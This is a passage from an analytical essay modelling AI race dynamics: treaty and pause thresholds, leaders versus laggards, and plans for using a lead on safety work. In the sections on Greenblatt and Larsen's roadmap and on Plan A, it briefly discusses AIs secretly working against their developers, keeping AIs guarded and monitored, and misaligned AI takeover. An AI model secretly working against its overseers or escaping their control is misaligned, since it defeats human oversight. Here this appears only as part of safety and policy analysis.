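| 20% (31%) | 27% | 42% |
| 50% (83%) | 7% | 13% |

A leader who thinks the danger is substantial should therefore accept a treaty that will probably fail. It should sign a treaty only if it puts the risk at about 6 percent or more, and it would want to keep one only at 10 percent or more. Between those figures, it prefers the treaty to a race but would most like to cheat.

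A failed treaty could also make the race more or less dangerous. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work could move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military projects, and hardware and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. If a failed treaty raised the risk from 20 to 30 percent, the treaty would need a 51 percent chance of holding instead of 27. But if safety research during the pause cut the risk to 15 percent, a 2 percent chance would be enough, because the leader would lose its advantage but return to a safer race.

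#### When a cheater might be caught

Cheating also becomes less attractive if the other side notices in time to resume racing. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model this as part of a proposal for AI chips that could prove how their owners had used them. They set the value of a working agreement at 1, and of both losing and a catastrophe at 0. If a safe win is worth U and the first side to cheat wins the resulting race with probability a, the agreement is stable when

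U(1 − q)a < 1.

They suggest that U is at most 1.5 and q at least 10 percent. At those limits, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater's chance of winning, a, is above 74 percent. They expect quick detection to keep a close to 50 percent.

When the cheater is certain to win, the break-even probability is 1 − 1/U, or 33 percent if U is 1.5. This is the essay's formula with W = 0.5 and D = 1. Aarne and Petrie give the cutoff as 1/U, or 67 percent, but that doesn't follow from their condition. The correction strengthens their case for an agreement, since a lower risk is enough to sustain one.

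### Disputes over the payoffs

All these thresholds depend on how people value winning, losing and catastrophe. The most direct objection to the essay's 10 percent is that W may be as large as D. One reader commented that extinction would kill only the people alive now, while a winner could use the reachable universe's resources to pursue its own values, but doubted that actual decision-makers reason this way. If W equals D, the threshold is 50 percent. If W is twice D, it is 67 percent, which no credence in the earlier illustration can reach.

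A larger W also makes a later win more valuable, so it justifies breaking a halt only if waiting would put that win at risk. If a halt preserves prospects worth v, the threshold becomes (W − v)/(W + D). If W equals D and v is half of W, the threshold falls from 50 to 25 percent.

#### Longer lives

A leader might want ASI soon to live longer. Bostrom supposes that people would otherwise live another 40 years on average, and that aligned superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years. He calculates that launching it then raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97 percent. In the essay's terms, W is 1,360 years and D is 40. If aligned superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

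These figures compare launching now with never launching. If the launch were delayed five years, people would have about a 12 percent chance of dying first, assuming a constant death rate and a life expectancy of 40 more years. If the delay reduced the risk from AI to 5 percent, a person would have about an 84 percent chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, so waiting would be better if the present risk were above about 16 percent. In Bostrom's calculations, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

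A leader who wants a longer life has a reason to want someone to build ASI, but not necessarily to be the first to build it. A leader who expected the rival to share its medicine would lose less by letting the rival win. The essay's author replied to the reader that most government leaders don't currently consider life extension, although the heads of AI labs might. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Under the essay's formula, a 3 percent threshold would mean that a catastrophe was about 32 times as bad as a win was good.

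#### Power

Gan's model separates the value of surviving from the value of strategic control. In its main example, survival is worth 1 and full control is worth 4, and rivals who keep a pause share control equally. Keeping the pause is worth 2.5 and breaking it undetected is worth 3.2 at a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, so each side wants to cheat. If nothing else changed, cheating would lose its advantage at a risk of 34 percent.

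If control were worth 1, cheating wouldn't be worthwhile at any risk the model allows. If control were worth 10, the threshold would be 45 percent. The threshold would never exceed 55 percent, however much a leader valued power, because the pause already secures half the control at a lower risk. Gan says no evidence guides the choice of values for survival and control. Aarne and Petrie think a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put U between 2 and 10. For a cheater certain to win, the threshold would then be between 50 and 90 percent.

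#### A mild defeat

The same reader argued that a victorious rival would be unlikely to wipe out the losers, and that most of the losers' values might survive if the winner shared them. Grace similarly raises the possibility that any humans helped by a vast intelligence might end up creating much the same good future. Grace also reports the counterargument that a rival could permanently impose values it hadn't thought through.

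A milder defeat leaves the threshold for a trusted halt at 10 percent when D is 9W. But if a safe loss is no worse than nobody building, both sides prefer a race to a halt whenever the risk is below about 5 percent. A milder defeat also makes it much easier for one side to hold back alone. When a loss was as bad as a win was good, a side would stay out of a race only if it believed that joining would raise the risk from 10 to 20 percent. If a safe loss is worth 0.8W, an increase from 10 to 11 percent is enough to keep it out.

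But a mild defeat can encourage cheating, because a cheater who gets caught has less to fear from the race that follows. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this for cases where the risk of catastrophe is low. In their example, losing safely is worth nothing, and a side needs a 74 percent chance of winning before it will cheat. If losing safely were worth half as much as the agreement, a 61 percent chance would be enough.

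## How does the gap between leader and laggard change each side's best choice?

Most of the thresholds so far apply to rivals with equal chances of winning. A clear lead gives the two sides different thresholds, so one can have good reason to pause while the other has good reason to race. Roussel and colleagues map how each side's best choice depends on the size of the lead, Δ, and the cost of an uncontrolled ASI, C.

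### The model

Two states each choose once, at the same time, whether to race or to pause. As before, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W and a catastrophe is worth −C, where W is the winner's advantage. A state that pauses still finishes its ASI, which is certain to be safe. A state that races works faster, but if it wins, its ASI has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the size of its lead. The smaller σ is, the more reliably the leader wins. If σ is 0.1, a lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.2 gives it 88 percent. If one state races while the other pauses, the gap shifts by 0.15 in favor of the state that races.

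Each state has to make two comparisons. Let p be its chance of winning when both do the same. If its rival pauses, racing raises that chance to some higher value, p₁. The state gains W in the extra cases that it wins. But every win now carries a 15 percent chance of turning a payoff of 1 into −C. Pausing is better when

0.15(1 + C)p₁ > W(p₁ − p).

If its rival races, pausing lowers its chance of winning to some p₂. It still wins in p₂ of cases, and these are now free of danger. In the cases that it hands to the rival, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent whoever wins, so it loses W only in the 85 percent of them that end safely. Pausing is better when

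0.15(1 + C)p₂ > 0.85W(p − p₂).

The paper's appendix solves both conditions for C. With B = 0.15/σ, a state should pause

- against a pausing rival if C > W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − p)/0.15 − 1
- against a racing rival if C > 0.85W(e^B − 1)(1 − p)/0.15 − 1

The leader and the laggard have different values of p, so there are four thresholds in all.

### What a lead does to the thresholds

Suppose W is 1, so a safe loss is worth nothing, and σ is 0.1. At parity, racing against a pausing rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent, which is worth the danger only if C is below about 1.6. Pausing against a racing rival cuts the state's chance from 50 to 18 percent, which is worthwhile only if C is above about 8.9. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 1.6 and an assurance game when C is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each side pauses whatever the other does. The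 main version of the model by Abraham and colleagues has no such upper limit.

When one side has a lead of 0.2 and the laggard races, the leader's chance of winning is 88 percent if it races too and 62 percent if it pauses. If the leader pauses, the laggard's chance is 12 percent if it also pauses and 38 percent if it races. In both cases, racing raises a side's chance of winning by 26 percentage points. But the leader's pausing removes the danger from the 62 percent of cases in which it wins, while the laggard's pausing removes it from only the 38 percent it would have won by racing. The leader therefore pauses against a racing laggard once C is above about 1.35, while the laggard pauses alongside a pausing leader only once C is above about 3.6.

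| Lead | Both racing is stable below | Both pausing is stable above | Between the two values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.9 | 1.6 | either outcome is stable |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 2.8 | either outcome is stable |
| 0.2 | 1.35 | 3.6 | the leader pauses and the laggard races |
| 0.3 | never stable | 3.9 | the leader pauses and the laggard races |

Roussel and colleagues describe four "strategic worlds". When C is low enough, both states race (Preemption). When it is high enough, both pause (Safe Harmony). In between, if the lead is small, each state will pause if it trusts the other to do the same (Trust). If the lead is larger, only the leader pauses (Subversion).

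A lead therefore makes a joint pause harder to start, because the laggard needs a stronger reason to join. It also lowers the C at which the leader drops out and the mutual race ends. The change from Trust to Subversion comes at a lead of 0.15 + σ ln 0.85, or 0.134 here, regardless of the winner's advantage. This is slightly less than the 0.15 that racing is worth. With a lead of about that size, the leader can take every precaution and still have a roughly even chance of winning against a laggard that takes fewer.

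*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that a catastrophe is nine times as bad as a win is good, with both measured from a world in which nobody builds, halfway between winning and losing. On the scale used here, that makes C equal to 4. Two level states could then either race or both pause, but with a lead of 0.2 both would pause. If a catastrophe were only as bad as a win was good, C would be 0, and level states would race.

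### A cautious leader and a racing laggard

Suppose C is 2 and the lead is 0.2, so the leader pauses and the laggard races. The risk of catastrophe is the laggard's 38 percent chance of winning multiplied by 15 percent, or 5.7 percent. If the leader raced as well, the risk would be 15 percent. By pausing, the leader lowers the risk for both sides but gives the laggard a much better chance of winning.

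If the laggard paused too, the leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.51 to 0.88, while the laggard's would fall from 0.21 to 0.12. The leader would gain more than the laggard lost, so the two could make a deal. Both could promise that the winner would give the loser about 12 percent of the prize, with the promise cancelled if either side broke the pause. The laggard would then do as well by pausing as by racing, and the leader would still expect 0.79. As with the windfall clause, the difficulty is making a winner with ASI keep its promise.

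In Gan's simulation, a leader's caution can help even more. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the probability of catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 percent, almost as low as the 27 percent from a joint pause of the same length. But a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling raises the probability from 80 to 97 percent, and one that makes its researchers use older models raises it to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader late in development, when its AI is most dangerous, and give the follower time to bring a second, less safe system to the same level.

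As with Gan's joint pause, most of the benefit disappears if the follower's project remains dangerous until it is finished. The leader's 12-month pause then lowers the probability only from 99 to 94 percent.

#### Should the laggard stop first?

The online essay *Pause from Behind* gives the laggard the opposite advice. A laggard that can't win whatever it does should stop and prove that it has stopped, so that the leader can stop too without being overtaken. The laggard will lose either way, but if both stop, the leader's AI will be safer. This assumes that the laggard prefers the leader's victory to a catastrophe and that finishing second brings no benefit, such as a second-rate ASI that would still be very useful.

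The model of Roussel and colleagues supports this advice in some cases, if the laggard can move first. With a lead of 0.1 and C at 2, both states race if they choose at the same time, and the laggard can expect a payoff of −0.07. If the laggard first stops visibly and irreversibly, the leader's best response is to pause too, and the laggard can expect 0.27. The leader can't bring about a mutual pause by stopping first, because the laggard would then race and expect 0.34.

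At a lead of 0.2, the laggard gains nothing by stopping first, because the leader will pause in any case. Being far behind doesn't make the laggard pause in this model. Racing multiplies the laggard's chance of winning, however small, and the danger grows only in proportion, so the laggard's threshold levels off at about 4.2 as the lead grows. By then its choice hardly matters, since a racing laggard beats a pausing leader only 3 percent of the time at a lead of 0.5.

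Fudenberg and Koh find a similar division of roles in a model played over time. In their cautious equilibrium, a follower always races to catch up, while the leader may pause until the follower draws level. The follower's racing is less worrying in this model because the danger depends only on the most capable system, which the follower doesn't have while it is still catching up.

### A smaller prize and more luck

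A smaller winner's advantage lowers every threshold. So does a larger σ in the cases below.

| Winner's advantage and σ | Parity: both race below | Parity: both pause above | Lead of 0.2: both race below | Lead of 0.2: both pause above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 1.35 | 3.6 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 5.9 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 2.2 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

If a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, each side has less to fear from being overtaken. The laggard's threshold at a lead of 0.2 is then close to 2. Cutting W a little further, to 0.66, would produce a joint pause at C = 2.

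Doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 makes it much easier to leave a mutual race at parity. Racing against a pausing rival then raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 68 percent, rather than to 82 percent, so the state has less reason to take the risk. But more luck also makes a large lead less secure. With a lead of 0.3, the leader pauses against a racing laggard even at C = 0 when σ is 0.1, but only if C is at least 0.15 when σ is 0.2.

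In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, there is always a winner, and σ only determines how much luck affects who wins. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether and how ASI can be built, and say that states hold back when neither is sure that winning is possible. But adding a chance that ASI is impossible would reduce the stakes of racing and pausing equally and leave the thresholds unchanged. Their result is therefore about unpredictable races, and doubts about whether ASI is feasible don't strengthen it.

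### How much depends on the assumptions

#### The 15 percent risk

One source of the 15 percent figure is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey in which the median estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent. Three questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment had medians of 5 or 10 percent and means between 14 and 19 percent. The 15 percent figure is within the range of these answers, but none of these questions covered how much of the danger came from racing. In the model, all of the danger comes from racing and none from a careful developer.

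Suppose racing carries a 30 percent risk instead. The speed gained by racing doubles too, because the model uses one number for both. At parity, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, B is then 3, and the threshold for a joint pause becomes

(1 − e^(−3)) × 0.5/0.30 − 1 = 0.58.

The table compares this with a version in which the risk changes but the speed gained from racing stays at 0.15.

| Risk from racing | As in the paper: both pause above | As in the paper: both race below | Fixed speed: both pause above | Fixed speed: both race below |
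|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 32.1 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 | 0.3 | 3.1 |

In the paper's version, doubling the risk makes a joint pause easier to keep but a mutual race much harder to leave, because a state that pauses alone has only a 5 percent chance of winning. If the speed is fixed, greater danger makes it easier both to keep a pause and to leave a race. Which version is more realistic depends on how much time developers save by skipping the most important precautions, which nobody has measured.

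#### What a pause achieves

The model also assumes that full precautions always work. If alignment sometimes fails however careful the developer is, a pause reduces the risk less. Suppose a state that pauses still has a 5 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. At parity, a joint pause then requires a C of 2.7 instead of 1.6, and leaving a mutual race requires 13.8 instead of 8.9. If the risk is 10 percent, the values are 6.0 and 28.6. This kind of alignment difficulty makes racing more attractive in the model because the states cannot choose not to build.

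Suppose a moratorium did mean that nobody builds, as in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, and that each side valued this halfway between a safe win and a safe loss. A state that broke the moratorium would be the only one building, so it would be sure to win however far behind it started. If racing still carried a 15 percent risk, both sides would keep the moratorium when C was above 2.3, whatever the size of the lead. That threshold is higher than the 1.6 needed for a joint pause at parity, but lower than the 3.6 needed at a lead of 0.2, because the laggard no longer has to accept a contest it will probably lose. A leader that wants its rival to stop may therefore do better to offer a real halt than a slower race, although it would give up its likely victory.

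Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a state that has lost the race could still finish its own ASI, but their model leaves this out. If every project eventually finished and a racing project always carried its 15 percent risk, a laggard would endanger itself by racing even when it lost. At a lead of 0.2, it would then pause alongside a cautious leader once C was above about 1.3 instead of 3.6.

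#### Whether the two sides agree

The model assumes that both states put the same value on C. If their values differ, the laggard's matters more once there is a clear lead. At a lead of 0.2, a leader that puts C at 1.5 will pause whatever the laggard does, but both will pause only if the laggard puts C above 3.6. Persuading an already cautious leader to put a higher value on C would therefore not make a joint pause more likely.

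Disagreement about whose AI is safer can reverse the effect of C, the harm from a catastrophe. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the formula for how much better it is to lead than to follow includes C multiplied by how much safer a side thinks its own AI is. If a side thinks its own AI is safer, a larger C gives it a stronger reason to lead.

The same thing can happen in Roussel and colleagues' model. Suppose two evenly matched states each think racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if they win and a 30 percent risk if their rival wins. Each would then put the chance of catastrophe at 24.5 percent if it paused while its rival raced, and at 22.5 percent if it raced too. No value of C, however large, would make it pause.

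### Is the cost of losing control rising?

In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are moving towards the conditions for a moratorium because people increasingly see uncontrolled ASI as harmful. They cite 2023 polls in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction and 61 percent of Americans thought it posed risks to humanity. They also cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit that year and the national AI safety institutes that followed. They do not claim that states have reached the point of choosing a moratorium. They think current investment and rhetoric suggest that the major powers still expect racing to do them more good than harm, and that even if this changed, problems of trust and verification could prevent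 a pause.

This evidence is about concern, which depends on how likely a catastrophe seems as well as how bad it would be. C measures only how bad it would be compared with winning. Even before 2023, most people probably thought human extinction was far worse than losing a technology race, so the change since then may mostly be in how likely they think extinction is. In the model, that would raise the 15 percent and leave C unchanged. Two level states would then find a joint pause easier to keep, but unless racing gained them no extra speed, they would find it harder to leave a race already under way.

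## How much safety work can a lead pay for?

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a lead only changes the odds of winning. A real leader can also use the time its lead gives it to do safety work. Suppose making an AI safe takes m months of extra work, during which its capabilities don't improve, and the leader is k months ahead. The leader can finish the work and still come first only if k is greater than m.

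The laggard may close part of the gap by copying the leader. If copying closes a fraction c of the lead, the leader has (1 − c)k months left, so the leader needs to start with a lead of more than m/(1 − c) months.

| Extra safety work | Lead needed if the laggard copies nothing | If it copies a quarter of the lead | If it copies half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 1.3 months | 2 months |
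| 6 months | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 36 months | 36 months | 48 months | 72 months |

Theft could be worse for the leader than the case in the last column. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach the second or third of five security levels. A company at the fifth level could stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state, but no quick fix is likely to bring companies even to the fourth. A rival that stole the leader's newest model would trail only by the time it took to get the model running, however far behind it had been. It would still need the skill to use and improve the model.

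The leader also has to keep some of its lead, because a safe AI may be slower to improve than an unsafe one even after the extra safety work is finished. If a leader ends its pause two months ahead but then develops 20 percent more slowly than its rival, the rival catches up after ten months.

### Racing first and pausing later

Some supporters of racing want to use the lead for safety work. In a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner recommended that the United States compete fiercely to gain a "healthy lead". It could then "cash in" part of it to do more alignment work while AI was rapidly improving itself.

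In one ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, something similar works. The leading company stops at a crucial moment, gives up an AI it distrusts and starts again with AIs it can monitor. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, an online review of the team's later work, calls this ending more a "hail mary pass" than a strategy, written to show that a good outcome was possible in theory.

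Racing first and pausing later makes more sense than it may seem to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader would reach a critical level of capability in 24 months at normal speed, and its rival in 30. Racing doubles a developer's speed. The leader does safety work until the rival also reaches the critical level, and AIs at that level triple the speed of safety work. The last column gives the total safety work, in months at today's pace.

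| | Leader reaches the critical level after | Lead at that point | Safety work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 24 months | 6 months | 42 months |
| Only the leader races | 12 months | 18 months | 66 months |
| Both race | 12 months | 3 months | 21 months |
| Only the leader races, and the rival steals the result | 12 months | 1 month | 15 months |

If only the leader races, the rival still arrives after 30 months, but the leader has highly capable AIs to help for more of that time. If the rival races too, the total time, the lead and the amount of safety work all fall by half. Theft makes racing worse still, because a leader who raced would have done 15 months of work before the rival got the stolen model running, compared with 27 months for a leader who hadn't.

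So the case for gaining a margin depends on the rival neither speeding up nor stealing the result. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI but want to use AI throughout the economy. If he is right, an American race might start in the second row of the table, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that it would provoke China and end up in the third.

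A leader can also widen its lead by slowing its rival. If nobody races but the rival takes 36 months instead of 30, the leader can do 60 months of safety work, nearly as much as from racing alone. Anthropic similarly argues that democracies already have a strong position and mainly need to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count attempts to slow competitors as part of racing, and a rival might respond to them much as it would to other kinds of racing.

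### A plan for spending the lead

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project have worked out in detail how a company might use a short lead. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes their plan. They assume that a responsible company is between one and 12 months ahead and is willing to slow down for several months.

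The first phase lasts until AI triples the effective labour going into the company's AI research. After that, the company has to take seriously the possibility that its AIs are secretly working against it. It keeps making them more capable, but guards them closely and uses them for safety research. It pauses when the AIs are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research but it can't yet trust them to do so. It uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy, then hands the work over to them while it still has some lead left.

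Greenblatt and Larsen would pause this late because more capable AIs speed up safety work more and let researchers study the kind of system they are worried about. But waiting this long raises the risk of losing control before the pause. They would pause earlier if the company's methods for containing its AIs weren't keeping up, or if its lead were so large that it had no need to hurry.

Poor security is another reason to slow down early. If China's progress comes mostly from leaked American models and methods, American companies gain no lasting lead by racing. They would lose very little by agreeing to move only as fast as China would on its own. If that is half their normal speed, a stage of development that would have taken 12 months takes 24, which gives safety researchers an extra year even though the lead is close to zero.

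Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect their plan to make AI safe. They write that a lead of this size can't ensure a high degree of safety and that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome. They also consider having the leader stop and give its safety research to whoever overtakes it, but think companies are very unlikely to do this. Their plan is advice for a company that has only a short lead, and it isn't a reason to race for one.

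### The argument that racing uses up the time

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base part of their case against racing on a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer's capability frontier is the most capable AI it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range is the most capable AI it could build or deploy safely. Development is safe as long as the safety range stays above the frontier. Developers raise the range through safety research, and track both the range and the frontier through risk evaluation. When the frontier is about to pass the range, the developer needs what Carlsmith calls capability restraint, the ability to stop or slow down. Carlsmith later wrote an essay on restraint, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, speaking for himself while working at Anthropic.

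In the model, caution can use up a lead quickly. Suppose the frontier normally rises by one unit a month, the safety range rises by half a unit, and the frontier has just reached the top of that range. A careful leader now has to slow to half a unit a month while its rival continues at one. If the leader is six units ahead, the rival catches up in 12 months, and by then the leader's AI has gained six units of capability. To gain 20 units this way, the leader needs a lead of 20 units, or 20 months at the normal pace.

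Racing reduces how much safety work a developer can do at each level of AI capability. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before a more dangerous one replaces it. Competition also draws people and AIs away from safety and into improving capabilities and fending off rivals. If a developer halves both its time at each level and the share of its AI labour that goes to safety, it does a quarter as much safety work at each level.

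A racing developer also benefits less from the safety research it does. Dangerous-capability tests, forecasts and audits for hidden goals mostly help a developer judge when to stop, so they are of little use to one that can't stop. Because racing reduces the amount of safety work, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard it as a bet that alignment needs relatively little.

Their opponents can reply that alignment research depends on more capable AIs, both to study and to do the work. In Carlsmith's terms, pushing the frontier forward would also raise the safety range. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that there would still be less time at every level of capability. This is a good answer when both sides race, but a weaker one when a leader races alone and then stops for 18 months, as in the second row of the earlier table.

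They also doubt that anyone could get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. A country with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Large leads are hard to build if each advance requires more resources than the last, while the laggard can copy, steal or sabotage. A sudden burst of AI self-improvement could create a large lead, but with a greater risk of losing control, as Katzke and Futerman also argue.

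They use these arguments to turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game step by step. The table gives one side's payoffs at each step.

| Argument added | Both hold back | Hold back while the rival races | Race while the rival holds back | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the view of those who favor racing) | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| A mutual race is more dangerous | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| A lead may not bring dominance | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
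| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Doubts about the value of a lead aren't enough to make holding back the better choice. In the third row, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back and better if it doesn't, so a side with any doubt about its rival should still race. In the last row, holding back is better if the rival is more than 33 percent likely to do the same, but that threshold depends on the exact payoffs, and only their order is meant seriously. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

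In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung returned to Aschenbrenner's plan in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They object that it needs several things to go well besides the race. China would have to refrain from attacking before the United States finished. It would then have to accept American safety rules, or the United States would have to overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. The American government would also have to care enough about alignment to use the lead to work on it.

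### How large are the leads now?

Chan testified in April that the top Chinese models lagged American ones by "several months or more". American models were clearly ahead on a wide range of benchmarks, from mathematics to long tasks that AIs carry out on their own. His estimate suggests a lead closer to six months than to 36.

Benchmarks cover only models outsiders can test, so they can miss a lead in unreleased ones. This also makes it hard to tell how far apart the top American companies are. Greenblatt and Larsen assume a range of one to 12 months for planning, but they didn't measure it.

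A company's lead over its closest competitor limits how much time it can spend on safety work. If one American company is seven months ahead of China but only one month ahead of another American company, it can spend one month on safety work before the other American company catches up. To use the other six months, the American companies would have to slow down together.

A lead in computing power is harder to copy than a lead in models. A country that steals a model still needs the chips to run a huge number of copies as AI researchers. If progress comes to depend on how many it can run, a country with fewer chips could be further behind in research than in the quality of its models. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China but, as Rendall and colleagues point out, has repeatedly loosened the rules, for example by allowing shipments of Nvidia's H200 under certain conditions.

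### What a month of lead is worth

As AIs do more of the research, the leader can get more safety work done in each month of its lead, but only on the parts that AIs can speed up. Suppose alignment would take 36 months at today's pace. In one case, AI speeds up all of the work. In the other, a quarter of the work still takes nine months because people have to check results, pass laws and negotiate.

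| How much AI speeds up research | Time needed if all the work speeds up | Time needed if a quarter of it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 36 months | 36 months |
| 3 times | 12 months | 18 months |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 11.7 months |
| 100 times | 0.4 months | 9.3 months |

With a tenfold speed-up, a seven-month lead is more than enough in the first version, but in the second it is too short no matter how fast the AIs become.

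There are good reasons to expect something like the second version. Greenblatt and Larsen think that by the time of their pause, human understanding will be the bottleneck in safety research. Smarter AIs wouldn't help much, because people would have to understand the results so far before letting the AIs go further. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that alignment research can't by itself stop a country from starting a war to avoid losing the race, or stop people from gradually handing power to AIs because their competitors do. Those problems need laws, agreements and institutional changes, which take time.

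The lead also changes as AI speeds up research. If a laggard is behind by six months of progress at today's pace, it needs six months to catch up with a leader who has paused. If AI has made the laggard's research three times as fast, it needs only two months. But if only the leader has AIs that good, the gap grows until the leader pauses. A lead measured on today's models is therefore a poor guide to how long the leader could pause later.

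### Strategies for easier and harder alignment

If alignment needs more time than any lead provides, a developer has to get the time some other way. In *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, written for the think tank Convergence Analysis, Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024) compare three approaches at different levels of alignment difficulty. They favor cooperative development when alignment is manageable and there is plenty of time. Seeking a strategic advantage becomes more attractive when time is short or alignment is moderately difficult, and a global moratorium may be necessary when alignment is very hard. They don't say how many months of alignment work would call for a moratorium.

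Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute favor a halt more generally. According to *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, they compared four scenarios and preferred building the means to shut AI development down and then halting it, because this depends on the fewest conditions. By the essay's count, Google's safety plan depends on eight. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43 percent of the time. On this reasoning, a halt can be the better choice even for someone who thinks alignment is probably not very hard.

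The *AI 2027* team has also moved away from relying on a lead. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which came out in July 2026, recommends a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that the current path won't provide it. The deal is Plan A of five, which Timewell lists in its explainer:

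| Plan | What the leader does | Time this provides for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| D | races at full speed | almost none |
| C | spends some of its lead on safety | up to about 12 months |
| B | sabotages China's projects | the lead, plus any delay to China |
| A | makes a deal with China | about ten years |
| S | stops indefinitely | as long as the halt lasts |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a co-author of *AI 2027*, describes a plan in which the two countries would keep developing AI together until the mid-2030s, then pause once AIs were about as capable as the most brilliant humans. They would keep these AIs in heavily guarded data centres and put them to work on alignment. The plan resembles Greenblatt and Larsen's pause, but would allow years for this work instead of months.

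Under a deal, the lead that matters is the lead over anyone who cheats. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the remaining chips. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, apparently one of the plan's authors, sees about a 10 percent chance that a secret project would build AI that matches top human experts without being detected before 2040, and about a 50 percent chance that the deal will collapse or seriously weaken by then.

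If that 50 percent is spread evenly over ten years, the deal has an 81 percent chance of lasting 36 months, far longer than a lead of several months. If alignment takes 20 years, the chance that the deal lasts long enough falls to 25 percent. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says alignment has to be hard enough to make the plan necessary but feasible enough to finish before the plan falls apart. A complete halt would have to last just as long. The AI Futures Project rejects Plan S because it expects an agreement to be unstable unless AI keeps advancing and people share in the benefits.

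## Can rivals slow down once the race is under way?

Rivals with no agreement, or whose agreement has collapsed, will already be developing AI at full speed when they have to decide whether to slow down. David Tan, a finance researcher, argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the threat of a shared catastrophe won't stop either side from racing, however terrible the catastrophe would be. Fudenberg and Koh find that the threat can lead both sides to slow down if the danger is great enough. They disagree mainly because holding back affects neither the rival nor the danger in Tan's model, but can affect both in Fudenberg and Koh's.

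### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

Tan models two players who could each deploy an AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability p the AGI is aligned, in which case it is worth V to that player and nothing to the other. If it is misaligned, both players lose D. The payoffs are:

- deploying first: pV − (1 − p)D − I
- letting the rival deploy: −(1 − p)D

Both payoffs include the expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − p)D, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Deploying first is therefore better whenever V is greater than I/p, regardless of D.

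Suppose that deployment costs 1, the chance of alignment is 80 percent and each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe. V, the benefit of deploying an aligned AI, tends to rise as AI improves, and the players want to deploy first once it passes 1/0.8, or 1.25. But the expected loss from a catastrophe is 20, which brings the total with the deployment cost to 21. Deployment is therefore worth its risk only if 0.8V is more than 21, or V is above 26.25.

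Between those two values, the players deploy an AGI even though both expect it to make them worse off. At a value of 10, deploying first is worth −13, letting the rival deploy is worth −20, and nobody deploying is worth 0. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the harm from a catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, the range would still start at 1.25 but would extend to 251.25.

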